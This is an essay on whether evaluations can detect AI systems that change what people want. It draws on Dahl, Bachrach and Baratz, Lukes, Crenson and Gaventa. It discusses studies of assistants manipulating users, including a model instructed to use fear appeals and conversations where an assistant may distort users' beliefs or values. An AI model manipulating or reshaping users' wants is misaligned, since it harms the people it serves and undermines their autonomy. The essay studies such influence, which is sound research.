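# Can evaluations detect AI systems that shape what people want, and not only what they do?

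## What it means to shape a want, and what an evaluation would have to show

Preference shaping is influence that changes what someone wants, whether or not anyone intended it. Parents, schools and advertisers have long done it, and software can do it too. Recommender systems pick the next video or post a user sees, and AI assistants (chat programs that run on large language models) answer questions about work, health, money and love. Developers and governments test such systems for many kinds of harm, including manipulation. It is fairly clear how a test could detect a change in what people do, but much less clear how it could detect a change in what they want, because a person whose wants have changed may have nothing to complain about. Political scientists faced the same difficulty in the 1960s, when they debated how anyone could study power that produces no open conflict.

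### Behaviour, belief and want

Behaviour is what a person does, belief is what she takes to be true, and a want, or preference, is what she would choose or favour for its own sake or as a goal. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate belief from want using psychology's distinction between cognitive states, which describe what the world is like, and conative states, which are directed at bringing something about in it.

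An invented example shows how hard it can be to tell these apart from outside. In January, Ruth, a payroll accountant, wants to leave her firm and become a schoolteacher. She discusses the plan with an AI assistant several times a week, and by July she no longer wants to go. Her behaviour has hardly changed, since she is still at the same desk, and she would tell a researcher who asked that she was content.

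Suppose the assistant told Ruth what teachers earn, how long the training takes and what leaving would do to her pension. She has always wanted useful work and a decent income, and she now believes that teaching would cost her too much income. She still wants the same things from a job. If the figures were wrong and somebody corrected them, she would return to her plan.

Or suppose she learned nothing new about teaching, but over hundreds of exchanges the assistant treated a secure salary as the mark of a sensible life. By July she cares more about security and less about usefulness than she did before. Correcting her beliefs about teaching would not reverse this change, because those beliefs are already accurate.

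Or suppose Ruth's goals haven't changed and everything the assistant told her was true, but it never mentioned that her region has a salaried route into teaching. She compared staying where she was with a year of unpaid training, and decided to stay. If a friend told her about the salaried route, she would apply.

Ruth would answer "no" to "Do you still want to change jobs?" in every version, though only the version with the changed goal is a clear case of preference shaping. This is partly because she wanted to change jobs as a means to other things. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers: momentary urges, goals that serve as means, long-term commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. New information or a missing option can remove a goal that serves as a means without changing the value behind it. The paper's mathematical sketch gives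 a person's beliefs and preferences separate symbols, each changing over time as the person deals with an AI system. It treats both as hidden, so an observer has to infer them from the same behaviour, feedback and language. Real cases would also mix the versions, since someone who has come to care about security will probably start reading about pensions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, makes a similar division. It illustrates its categories with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might press her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft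 a public comment for her that does not say what she thinks, which distorts her action but leaves her beliefs and values intact. The scheme is stricter than the distinction between belief, want and behaviour, because its assessment of a value judgment depends on whether the judgment is *authentic*, not merely on whether it has changed. It also has no obvious place for Ruth's salaried route, unless not having heard of an option counts as an inaccurate belief.

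### Power over what people do, and over what they want

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the definition from which most later argument starts: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense depends on what B would have done without A. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, nobody credits him with power over traffic, since they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts cars that would otherwise have gone straight ahead does have power over the drivers.

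Dahl turned this into a measure, the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

His example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is zero and so is the teacher's power. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. The measure does not depend on what A intended, which suits AI systems, whose effects on users may be intended by nobody. But it measures changes in what B *does*. The same arithmetic could be applied to what B wants, but an evaluator would then have to find out what B wants in both conditions, and behaviour may not reveal it.

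Dahl and his colleagues, known as pluralists, studied power by recording who won contested decisions in city politics. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses complaints that never reach a decision. In *Power* (2005; first edition 1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes went further and argued that A also exercises power over B by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants". He presented the positions as three views of power, each broader than the one before.

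| View | How A prevails | What a researcher looks for | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional (Dahl and the pluralists) | A wins open conflicts | Whose stated preferences win when decisions are made | Ruth asks her firm for leave to retrain, and the firm refuses |
| Two-dimensional (Bachrach and Baratz) | A also keeps issues off the agenda | Grievances that people hold but that never come up for decision | Ruth wants to ask, knows how such requests go down, and says nothing |
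| Three-dimensional (Lukes) | A also shapes wants, so that no conflict arises | A gap between what people want and their "real interests", meaning roughly what they would want if they could choose with relative autonomy from A | Ruth no longer wants to leave |

The middle row depends on the idea of a non-decision, which is the suppression of a possible demand before it becomes an open issue on which anyone decides. A council that votes to shelve a proposal has made a decision, whereas a non-decision leaves no vote to record because the proposal never arrives. Bachrach and Baratz took an example from a study of a small American town given the name Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, and nobody had ruled against them. But they prudently kept quiet because rural values dominated the town, custom required unanimity on every public question, and people from outside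 the professions held the leading posts.

Ruth's assistant never mentioned the salaried route, which looks much like a non-decision because a question that might have mattered to her never came up. Her case is harder to detect than Springdale, though. The administrators there knew what they were not asking for, so a patient interviewer could have learned it from them, whereas Ruth has no grievance to confide. She falls somewhere between the two lower rows of the table, because Lukes treats people's acceptance of their situation, when they can see no alternative to it, as one of the effects of power.

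### What an evaluation is, and why it needs a baseline

An evaluation of an AI system is a test with a fixed procedure that developers, regulators or outside researchers run to learn what the system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations examine only the system's output. Influence on people is hard to establish from output alone, so some researchers run experiments with human participants instead.

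In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a large recent study from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of food supplements. About a third then read information cards with no AI involved. The others chatted with the model, which had instructions to push one side and, for half of these participants, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. Everyone marked the scale again and could then act on their final answer, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

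The group with the cards is the control group, which goes through the same procedure without the thing being tested. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, which makes the comparison fair. If they had chosen for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might already have been more persuadable or more bored. With enough participants, random assignment evens out such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure, so the treatment probably caused any gap between the groups afterwards.

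Suppose, again with invented figures, that 4,000 people who want to change jobs join a six-month trial. Of these, 2,000 chosen at random get an assistant and the rest do not. At the end, 40 per cent of the assistant's users have lost the wish to move, but so have 35 per cent of the control group, because of promotions, new babies, a bad labour market or second thoughts. The effect of the assistant is the difference, five percentage points, or 0.05 on Dahl's measure. We cannot tell from the trial which individuals make up those five points, and Ruth might well have changed her mind in either group.

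An evaluation uses a control group to estimate what the same people would have thought, wanted or done without the influence. That outcome, which nobody can observe, is the relevant counterfactual, and the comparison condition used in its place is the baseline. Every claim of influence needs a baseline because change can only be measured against something. A baseline also helps avoid mistaking prediction for influence. In his work on the US Senate, Dahl described a "chameleon", a senator who always guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way, and so looks on paper like the most powerful member of the chamber. An assistant that is good at predicting where a user's wishes are heading, and answers accordingly, would look influential for the same reason. If a control group's wishes drifted the same way, that would show the assistant was predicting the change rather than causing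 it.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. The cards in the DeepMind experiment were one-sided, so the study measured how much more a chatbot moved people than the cards did, not how much it moved them compared with no intervention. On food supplements, people who chatted with the model without the manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen an existing leaning than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues note that the cards were unusually persuasive on that topic, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from focus groups. The same chatbot would probably have looked more persuasive if the cards had been less so.

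The experiment does not separate belief from want. By the researchers' own definition, its "belief change" measure covers both and is distinct only from behaviour. One choice was between a supplement that brings quick sleep but risks grogginess the next morning and a slower one with less of that risk. A participant whose rating moved from 30 to 70 may have come to think grogginess less likely, or may have come to mind it less. For many purposes this does not matter, since a company that wants to know whether its model can sway people learns that in either case. But to claim that the model changed what people *want*, the evaluators would also have to show that the gap between the groups persists once everyone has the same correct facts and has heard of the same options.

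### Why satisfaction scores cannot settle the matter

User satisfaction scores alone cannot show whether a system has shaped what people want, though they would be far easier to collect. A score reflects how well what the system offers fits what the user wants at the moment of rating, and that fit can improve because either one changes. Suppose Ruth's assistant gives her a list of vacancies, nearly all in accountancy. She rates the list two stars out of five in January and five in July. The developer may have added teaching posts, or Ruth may have stopped wanting to teach, and the rating would be the same either way. Kanwal and Tran make the general point that whether a system satisfies expressed preferences does not show whether it respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping what they come to want. Scoring July's list against January's wishes would catch the changed goal, but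 the assistant would also lose marks if it had changed Ruth's mind by giving her accurate pension figures.

Some evidence suggests that approval and influence can rise together. Sharma and colleagues found that, in feedback Claude users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. This does not prove that anyone's wants changed. As the researchers acknowledge, some people may just like to defer. But it does make a high rating poor evidence that a system isn't shaping what users want.

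Ratings are an imperfect measure even of what people want now. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared the qualities users said in a survey that they cared about in AI answers with the answers they rated highly. Ratings were associated at least as strongly with features the survey did not ask about, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, as with textual signs of the qualities it did ask about.

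The absence of complaints is also weak evidence that users' values have not shifted. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had written for them. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but they warn that this is not evidence that none occurred. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, and a user who had not noticed her values shifting would have had no reason to mention it.

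## The view that only observable conflict and behaviour can be studied

The pluralists would not have accepted an unnoticed shift in values as a finding. In their view, anyone who says that A has influenced B must be able to point to something B did or said differently. They came to this position while arguing against two books, Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) and C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* (1956). Hunter described a large American city as run by a small group, and Mills described the whole country that way. Dahl replied in 1958 that neither writer had examined a set of actual decisions to see whether the group got its way. According to Merelman's 1968 defence of the pluralists, *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, researchers in the school of Hunter and Mills usually asked who had a reputation for power, or assumed that people with the means of power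 must be using it.

Dahl proposed a stricter test, which Lukes reproduces. A researcher who suspects that an elite rules a city has to define the group clearly, find a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of any other likely group, and show that it regularly prevails. The test is attractive because the elite theory can fail it, since the group may have no common view or may lose.

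### Counting wins in New Haven

Dahl applied his approach to New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). He studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he identified who had initiated the proposal that went through, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and who had made a proposal that failed. He tabulated these as individual successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential.

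Mostly, different people won in different areas, and no single group dominated all three. The city's social and economic elites were also largely separate. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, notes that by Dahl's criteria the city had 231 social notables and 238 economic ones, and only 24 people were both. Dahl also argued that ordinary voters had indirect influence, because politicians considered the next election when making decisions. Wolfinger, who had watched the city's mayor, Richard Lee, at work, reports that Lee was constantly concerned about the next election.

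The pluralists concentrated on conflict because it shows what each side wants. Nelson Polsby, another of the group, thought that direct conflict came closest to an experimental test of who can affect outcomes. If a mayor wants a road and the shopkeepers want a market, and the city builds the road, we know what the shopkeepers would have chosen without guessing at their interests, because they said so. Lukes thinks this method is far too narrow, but he grants that open conflict supplies the relevant counterfactual ready-made.

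### The proposals that never came up

Bachrach and Baratz first raised their objection about issues kept off the agenda in a 1962 article. Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that it became the most cited article the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005.

New Haven shows why the objection worried people. A citizens' commission that included leading businessmen raised no objection to Lee's redevelopment plans, and Dahl took this as part of his evidence that business did not control redevelopment. But the commission would also have raised no objection if it, or the interests behind it, had been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only the bills that Congress will like,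 so every bill passes even though the president has no power over Congress.

Wolfinger answered that the commission's silence was only one part of Dahl's case. He also gives figures suggesting that Lee's programme was bold. In 1966 New Haven scored about $790 per head on a measure of the size of urban renewal programmes, against an average of about $54 for all cities. A mayor who dared to propose only what business would tolerate probably wouldn't have built such a large programme, unless business wanted redevelopment too, which the figures can't rule out.

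In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that a non-decision is a non-event and so cannot be observed. They agreed that nobody can see a non-decision itself, but argued that a researcher can see a latent issue, such as a grievance that people share in private. She can also see what E. E. Schattschneider called the "mobilization of bias", meaning the values, rules and procedures that favour some demands over others. She can then study how that bias affects the issue. Bachrach and Baratz answered the complaint that this would require mind-reading by replying that courts infer intent from conduct. They conceded that their approach was less workable than Dahl's.

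In one of their own examples, a sentry points a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt, and he halts. On their definition, the sentry exercised power if the man feared the gun, but not if he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. The man's behaviour is the same in both cases. They also describe a young man who obeys his rich uncle, perhaps because he admires wealth and perhaps because he hopes to inherit it, and they accept that such a person may be unable to say honestly which it is. A pluralist would take this as a reason to record the obedience without trying to determine the motive.

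### Why non-events make poor evidence

Polsby, whom Lukes quotes at length, objected that there are infinitely many non-events. On the evening when a council approves a car park, it also fails to build a library or abolish parking fees, and a researcher has to decide which of these failures matter. Polsby accepted studying outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but added that if residents pursued them openly, the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of detecting them anyway. He rejected letting an outsider select the missing outcomes without regard to what residents want or do, because this was likely to prejudice the result. For example, if the council never discussed taking over the bus company or selling the parks, a socialist can conclude that somebody suppressed the first question, and a libertarian that somebody suppressed the second.

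Once the researcher has settled on an issue, she can still call residents' agreement a "false consensus", a phrase Merelman took from Dahl, even if they say they are perfectly happy with things as they are. Merelman objected that nothing could refute such a claim, citing the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. The researcher can treat residents' objections to the elite as evidence of domination and their silence as evidence of a deeper domination. Polsby had already said much the same about theories of class. An analyst who assigns a class its "real" interests can accuse any members who disagree with him of false consciousness, and nothing they do could prove him wrong.

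The worry was also practical. In *Power and Poverty* (1970), their book on poverty and race in Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a non-decision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarks that on this definition officials seem to make a non-decision every time they win. The examples he found in the book include conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and the main business association's warm support for racial integration, which counted on the ground that it helped keep middle-class and militant black residents apart. It is hard to think of anything the city's leaders could have done that would not have counted. This is partly because the new definition was looser than the 1963 version, which required a grievance that never grew into an issue.

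Merelman and Wolfinger also doubted that suppression works as smoothly as the theory implies. Both went back to Springdale, the small town whose school administrators had kept their grievances to themselves. Merelman notes that the town's elite could not maintain a consensus even among its own members. Wolfinger describes a Community Club there that prodded the village board into action. When the backers of a measure had enough support, the board gave way because it feared that they would otherwise run rival candidates, so anticipated reactions could also work in the residents' favour. Wolfinger also cites Seattle, where most of the people whom a researcher had listed as the city's most influential favoured a "right-to-work" law, which would have banned compulsory union membership. These supposedly powerful people were afraid to support the law in public, and it failed.

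### Power, or a mistaken theory

Wolfinger argued that the idea of non-decisions relied on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that are difficult or impossible to get. He added that even the data researchers could get would not support sensible conclusions about who has power.

Wolfinger could support his second charge by quoting his opponents, Bachrach and Baratz. They had written in their book that there was little point in questioning the people concerned, who might be unaware of what had happened, anxious to conceal it or too preoccupied with their defeat. Without such questioning, researchers lose the most obvious source of evidence about what people want. Bachrach and Baratz did have a sample survey of Baltimore residents, but Wolfinger found almost no mention of its results in the book.

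The third charge is the hardest to answer. Suppose a theory of people's interests predicts that tenants in damp flats will demand repairs if left to themselves, and the tenants demand nothing. The landlord's power may have kept them quiet, or the theory may be wrong about how tenants behave. Wolfinger argued that the researcher cannot tell which explanation is right. The theory could be wrong, for example, because a tenant who badly wants the repairs may still leave the campaigning to her neighbours. Wolfinger mentions the economist Mancur Olson's argument that it can be rational to stay out of collective action, because one person's effort is unlikely to change the result.

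None of this proves that hidden power was absent, as Lukes replied. He thought Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities showed how a researcher could find it. But Wolfinger needed only the weaker claim that a researcher who sees only that people are silent has no grounds for saying why.

Bachrach and Baratz agreed with their critics on the case that matters most for preference shaping, where everyone appears to accept the status quo. Lukes quotes their admission, in the 1970 book, that nobody can then determine empirically whether the consensus is genuine or the product of non-decisions. They suggested leaving the problem to philosophers. In their view, a researcher who finds no open or concealed conflict must presume that people agree. By that rule, somebody like Ruth, who in July tells everyone that she is content with her job, would count as content. Bachrach and Baratz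 were less sure by 1975, when they suspected in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* that their own idea of an interest, which depended on what people consciously felt, was too narrow for cases where no dissent appears.

### A partial defence of non-decisions

In *Comment*, a response to Wolfinger, Frey (1971) tried to defend the study of non-issues by splitting it into two steps. The researcher first gives grounds for expecting that somebody would try to exert influence on a question, then looks for whatever prevented the attempt. The first step partly answers Polsby, since it excludes non-events that nobody had reason to expect. How well it answers Wolfinger depends on where the expectation comes from. If it comes from a theory of interests, his dilemma returns, because the theory may be wrong. If it comes from a similar town where people did raise the question, the expectation is better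 supported, though the towns may differ in ways the researcher has overlooked.

In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger conceded that anyone who studies only overt conflict will miss many exercises of power, and said he knew of no researcher who disputed this. One of Dahl's indices in New Haven counted proposals that passed without opposition. Baldwin also defends Dahl, objecting that *Who Governs?* contains six working measures of influence and that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one. I think these points are fair, and they make the pluralist view more defensible than its reputation suggests. Pluralists can study influence without open conflict, as long as the influence leaves some trace in what people do or say.

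Scholars still disagreed about whether the concept of a non-decision was needed. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that it conflated covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works. Where someone deliberately keeps an issue off the agenda, there is a decision to find, so ordinary analysis of decisions can deal with it. Bachrach and Baratz replied that Debnam contradicted himself, because he also described such acts as unobservable non-events. Debnam's distinction is still useful. If a company instructs its assistant to steer users away from a subject, an investigator may be able to find the instruction. If the assistant rarely mentions the subject because it was rare in the training data, there may be no such decision to find, and an evaluator would have to work from the effect on users.

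### What a pluralist would accept as a test of AI

Dahl could not rerun New Haven's politics without its businessmen, so he relied heavily on conflict to show what people would otherwise have chosen. An evaluator of AI systems can instead use a control group, which serves the same purpose as open conflict did for Polsby. A pluralist could therefore accept an evaluation of users who were entirely content with the assistant, provided that it measured something they did or said.

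The Google DeepMind experiment on manipulation comes close to what this view requires, because it compared what people in different groups said and did. It did not separate beliefs from wants, but a pluralist can accept this, since the researchers can report that a stated attitude changed without saying whether a belief or a want had changed. Some laws on manipulation also use an effect on behaviour as a test.

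The objections to non-decisions also suggest how to design such a test. To meet Polsby's objection, evaluators would base their outcomes on what participants say they want at the start, rather than on their own list of what users ought to care about. To meet Merelman's, they would state in advance which results would count against the claim of influence. In the invented trial of people who hoped to change jobs, they would report the five-point difference in how many still said they wanted to move, without claiming that the contented users still wanted to leave deep down.

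A control group also weakens Wolfinger's dilemma. Suppose the evaluators' theory predicts that people who know the facts about teaching will want to teach, but the assistant's users don't want to. The assistant is probably the reason if the prediction fails only among its users, and probably not if it fails just as badly in the control group. But the trial only compares the two groups, so it cannot show whether either group's wants were free of influence to begin with.

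Within those limits, the method would detect a good deal. A change like Ruth's would add to the totals even though she never complained, but the totals would not show why it happened. A pluralist could investigate further, as long as each step measured something observable. For example, the evaluators could tell everyone in both groups about the salaried route into teaching and count the applications. If the assistant's users still applied less often than the control group, a pluralist would report the difference and decline to say whether their wants had changed.

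## The view that hidden influence can be shown by a counterfactual and a mechanism

Lukes argues that the difficulty of proving hidden influence does not show that it is absent. He also thinks a researcher can sometimes support a claim of hidden influence by justifying the expectation that people would otherwise have thought, wanted or acted differently, and by specifying the mechanism that kept them from doing so.

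### What every claim of power implies

The argument starts from Dahl's own definition of power. Saying that the policeman has power over the drivers he diverts implies that they would have gone straight ahead without him, which nobody observed. Every claim of power contains a relevant counterfactual of this kind, including Dahl's claims about New Haven. When there is no open conflict to supply the counterfactual, the researcher has to find other grounds for it.

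The pluralists therefore rely on unobserved alternatives as much as Lukes does, but they disagree with him about what evidence can support claims about those alternatives. Lukes also lets the word "do" in Dahl's definition cover thinking, wanting and feeling, so a claim that A changed what B wants has the same structure as a claim that A made B turn left, though the evidence is harder to get.

The counterfactual alone does not show who is responsible. If the tenants of one damp building stay silent while tenants elsewhere demand repairs, the landlord may have kept them quiet, or a neighbour may be fixing things for free. To blame the landlord, a researcher would have to find something he did, or failed to do, that kept them quiet.

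### Effective and operative power

Dahl's definition has a problem when two influences push the same way. Suppose that Ruth's assistant and her husband both keep telling her that a secure salary matters most, and that either of them alone would have changed her mind. Without the assistant, she would still have given up teaching because of her husband. The probability that she gives it up is therefore 1 with or without the assistant, so on Dahl's measure the assistant's power is 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives zero for the husband, even though she would still want to teach if neither of them had influenced her.

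Lukes deals with such cases by distinguishing two senses of exercising power. A exercises *effective* power when A's action makes the difference to what B does. A exercises *operative* power when A's action is enough to produce the result but something else is too, so the result is overdetermined. For operative power, the relevant counterfactual is what B would have done without A and without the other sufficient causes. An experiment that withholds only the assistant cannot detect operative power, which matters if people use several AI systems with similar leanings.

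Lukes offers no method for identifying operative power and sets the problem aside as "a whole issue in itself". An evaluator who finds no difference between her groups could always use the idea to claim that some other cause was having the same effect, and Merelman would rightly object that nothing could refute her. She would need separate evidence that the other cause existed and was strong enough to have that effect.

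### Two steel cities

Lukes takes his main example from *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities took so long to make dirty air a political issue. Crenson found that pollution levels and the cities' social make-up did not fully explain the delay. He then studied two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with equally dirty air and similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

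East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its air pollution law. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city. Crenson argued that the company kept pollution off Gary's agenda for years mainly through its reputation for power, because people anticipated its reaction and did not raise the matter. Its executives hardly had to do anything. One campaigner, who thought an open fight would have helped, recalled that they would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible and never commit themselves. When the threat of state or federal action finally put the issue on the agenda, the company influenced the law's content without taking any action.

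Crenson then tested his explanation against interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it also seemed less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. Cities concerned with business development also tended to ignore dirty air.

Lukes thinks Crenson justified both the counterfactual and the mechanism. People would presumably rather not be poisoned, and similar people acted sooner in East Chicago, where no single company was so dominant. The mechanism was the company's reputation and its evasiveness.

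### What the comparison of cities can support

The comparison partly meets Wolfinger's objection, since it bases the expectation that Gary would act on what a similar city did. It also helps answer his point about collective action. Clean air benefits each resident a little while its costs fall on a few firms, so residents have little reason to campaign and firms have strong reasons to resist, as Crenson himself said. But this was also true in East Chicago, so it cannot by itself explain why Gary acted thirteen years later.

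Still, Gary had both a dominant employer and a strong party, so comparing it with East Chicago cannot by itself show which caused the delay. The 51 cities provide slight evidence that it was the company. Strong parties generally hindered the pollution issue, but they seemed to help it where industry had a reputation for power. Crenson's explanation was that party leaders hoped to gain influence with industry. If that held in Gary, the party should have brought the issue forward, which makes the company the likelier cause of the delay. But steel companies were not randomly assigned to cities, and East Chicago may simply have had a more energetic official in 1949.

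Crenson's use of reputations is easier to defend than Hunter's, which the pluralists considered a mistake. Officials who keep quiet because they believe a company is powerful are responding to its reputation, whether or not the company could have harmed them.

It is less clear what Gary's residents would have chosen. Lukes says they would have preferred not to be poisoned, but he repeatedly adds the assumption that clean air would not have cost them their jobs. That is a large assumption in a city that depended on one steel company. A steelworker who feared that a pollution law would close the mill could prefer dirty air and a wage even if no one had tampered with his wants. *Steel Mills Can Steal From the Least Powerful*, a Sierra Club campaigning column from the 2020s, still describes people in places like Gary as forced to choose between their health and their jobs.

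In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes suggests that the workers' real interest was in having both jobs and clean air, which would require pollution controls throughout the United States so that no town lost out by acting alone. That may well be right, but it concerns what Gary's residents would want if the whole country had different laws, while the original question was what they would have wanted without US Steel's influence.

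Crenson's study also has a more basic limit as evidence of preference shaping. It explains why an issue failed to emerge, which can happen without any change in what people want. Some people in Gary were campaigning for clean air all along, and others may have wanted it but thought it pointless to ask. Crenson did suggest that local institutions have considerable control over "what people choose to care about", but the dates on which two cities passed laws do not measure what anyone cared about. Lukes himself places the study on the borderline between the second and third views of power.

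### What people do when control loosens

Another way to support the counterfactual is to watch how people behave in what Lukes calls "abnormal times", when the apparatus of power is removed or relaxed. He takes the idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who observed that a group may profess one view of the world and occasionally act on another. Gramsci's example was the Church, which suffered great losses when the French Revolution interrupted its regular contact with the faithful. Lukes adds the example of how Czechs reacted when the Communist authorities relaxed their control in 1968.

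Lukes looks for similar evidence in ordinary times, in how people respond to chances to escape a low position. In India, lower castes often adopted the diet and rites of the Brahmins, the highest caste, to rise within the caste system, although in theory the system forbade it. This suggests that the system did not rest on genuine agreement about values. A critic could object that people who try to rise within a system accept it. Lukes therefore puts more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the system, to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality.

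Gaventa (1982), in *Power and Powerlessness*, applied Lukes's ideas to the Clear Fork Valley in the Appalachian coalfields. Outside companies controlled the valley's land and minerals, and Gaventa wanted to know why such glaring inequality produced so little open rebellion. He traced the valley's history from its industrial beginnings through the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933, and on to local elections and a reform movement inside the miners' union. He concluded that power had kept some issues and voices out of politics, and that in its extreme form it could lead people to accept and even defend an unjust order.

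Gaventa could compare the valley with its own past, rather than with another place as Crenson did. This removes some of the differences that complicate the comparison of Gary and East Chicago, but it introduces others, because the coal industry and the country also changed over the years. The protests of 1929 to 1933 are at least evidence against the idea that people in the valley were passive by nature. The defeat of those protests suggests that people may have stayed silent later because they had learned to fear the consequences. Such fear would be a mechanism, but it may not have changed what they wanted.

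Some people in the region did organise later. Gaventa recounts in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2018) how small groups in communities that mining companies tightly controlled grew into two statewide organisations that fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Both organisations emerged from research in which activists documented who owned the land. If the research moved people to act, they may have wanted fair taxes all along but lacked the facts, much as Ruth would return to her plan if somebody corrected the assistant's figures.

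Evidence from loosened control is therefore ambiguous, because people who protest as soon as it is safe may have been hiding their wants rather than lacking them. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott argued that slaves, serfs and peasants usually hide their wants in this way, deferring to their masters in public and mocking them in private. He thought Gaventa had missed some of this hidden resistance, and Gaventa now accepts that a researcher who asks only why people are quiet may underestimate it. Lukes replies that Scott drew mostly on openly coercive societies, where people have the most reason to pretend, and that pretence and real acceptance can coexist in the same person.

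If people protest only after months of meetings and speeches, the organisers may have partly shaped their new wants. Lukes says this kind of evidence is indirect and will never be conclusive.

### Who decides what people's real interests are

In 1974, Lukes wrote that when A has power over B, B's real interests are what B would have wanted without A's influence. He insisted that only B has the right to say what these interests are, by choosing independently of A's power, for instance through democratic participation. He meant this to rule out a tyrant's claim to know what is good for his subjects.

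He also endorsed a test from the political theorist William Connolly, set out in *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981). Under this test, policy x is more in A's interests than policy y if A, having experienced the results of both, would choose the results of x for himself. Ruth would teach for a year, do payroll for a year, and then choose. This makes the idea of a real interest less mysterious, but the year of teaching might change what she cares about, and the order of the two years might affect her choice.

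*Must Radicals be Marxists?* also replies to the political scientist R. A. Young, who objected that people free of anyone's power do not necessarily act in their own interests. The reply is that Lukes's view does not require them to. An autonomous person can act against her interests, but those interests must bear some relation to what she would autonomously prefer.

Other critics doubted whether anyone could know what people would prefer in such conditions. Alan Bradshaw wrote in 1976 that the thought experiment leads towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". If we remove US Steel from a Gary resident's life, we should perhaps also remove the party, the union, the church and his father's opinions, and it is unclear who would then be left to have preferences. Ted Benton argued in 1981 that the observer still decides what B's interests are, because the observer chooses the imaginary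 conditions. The observer must decide how much of A's power to take away, and what to do if a third party, C, is also influencing B. If we imagine B with a completely different upbringing, it is also unclear whether the person choosing is still B.

In 2005, Lukes conceded much of this. He agreed that any claim about the third dimension of power requires a standpoint outside the people concerned. He also said that what counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, and that there is no "canonical set" of such interests. He still thought that evidence could bear on the question. His example, from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. He calls this evidence compelling if a researcher can show that no third source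 of pressure was acting on the women. This is hard to show, since a development group is likely to have its own views about deference.

If real interests depend on the researcher's framework, two careful researchers could assign different interests to the same steelworker. An evaluator could not report as fact that a system had turned people against their real interests. But a claim of influence does not depend on that finding. An evaluator can ask what Ruth would have wanted without the assistant and leave open whether that would have been better for her.

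Other changes in the 2005 edition make this separation easier. Lukes withdrew his definition of power as affecting B "in a manner contrary to B's interests", because A can also be powerful by advancing B's interests. He admitted that he had treated each person's interests as a single thing, when they are many and often conflict, as a steelworker's interests in health and wages do. He also accepted that power is a capacity that its holder may never use. Similarly, instructing a model to manipulate people, as Akbulut and colleagues did, can show that it is able to manipulate them, but not how often it does so in ordinary conversation.

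### When nobody seems to have done anything

The mechanism can also be hard to show because, according to Lukes, power of the third kind may consist of inaction, the powerful may not know they are exercising it, and they may be a group or an institution with no single will. US Steel's silence is an example of inaction whose effects a researcher can describe, because a clear statement from the company might have started the fight that the campaigner wanted.

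Critics have explained such cases without appealing to power. The political scientist Keith Dowding argued that some people are systematically lucky, meaning that their position in society gets them what they want without their having to act. He proposed distinguishing them from the powerful by seeing what happens when someone challenges them, since only the powerful can respond. He also argued that groups often fail to act because they have trouble organising, whether or not anyone opposes them.

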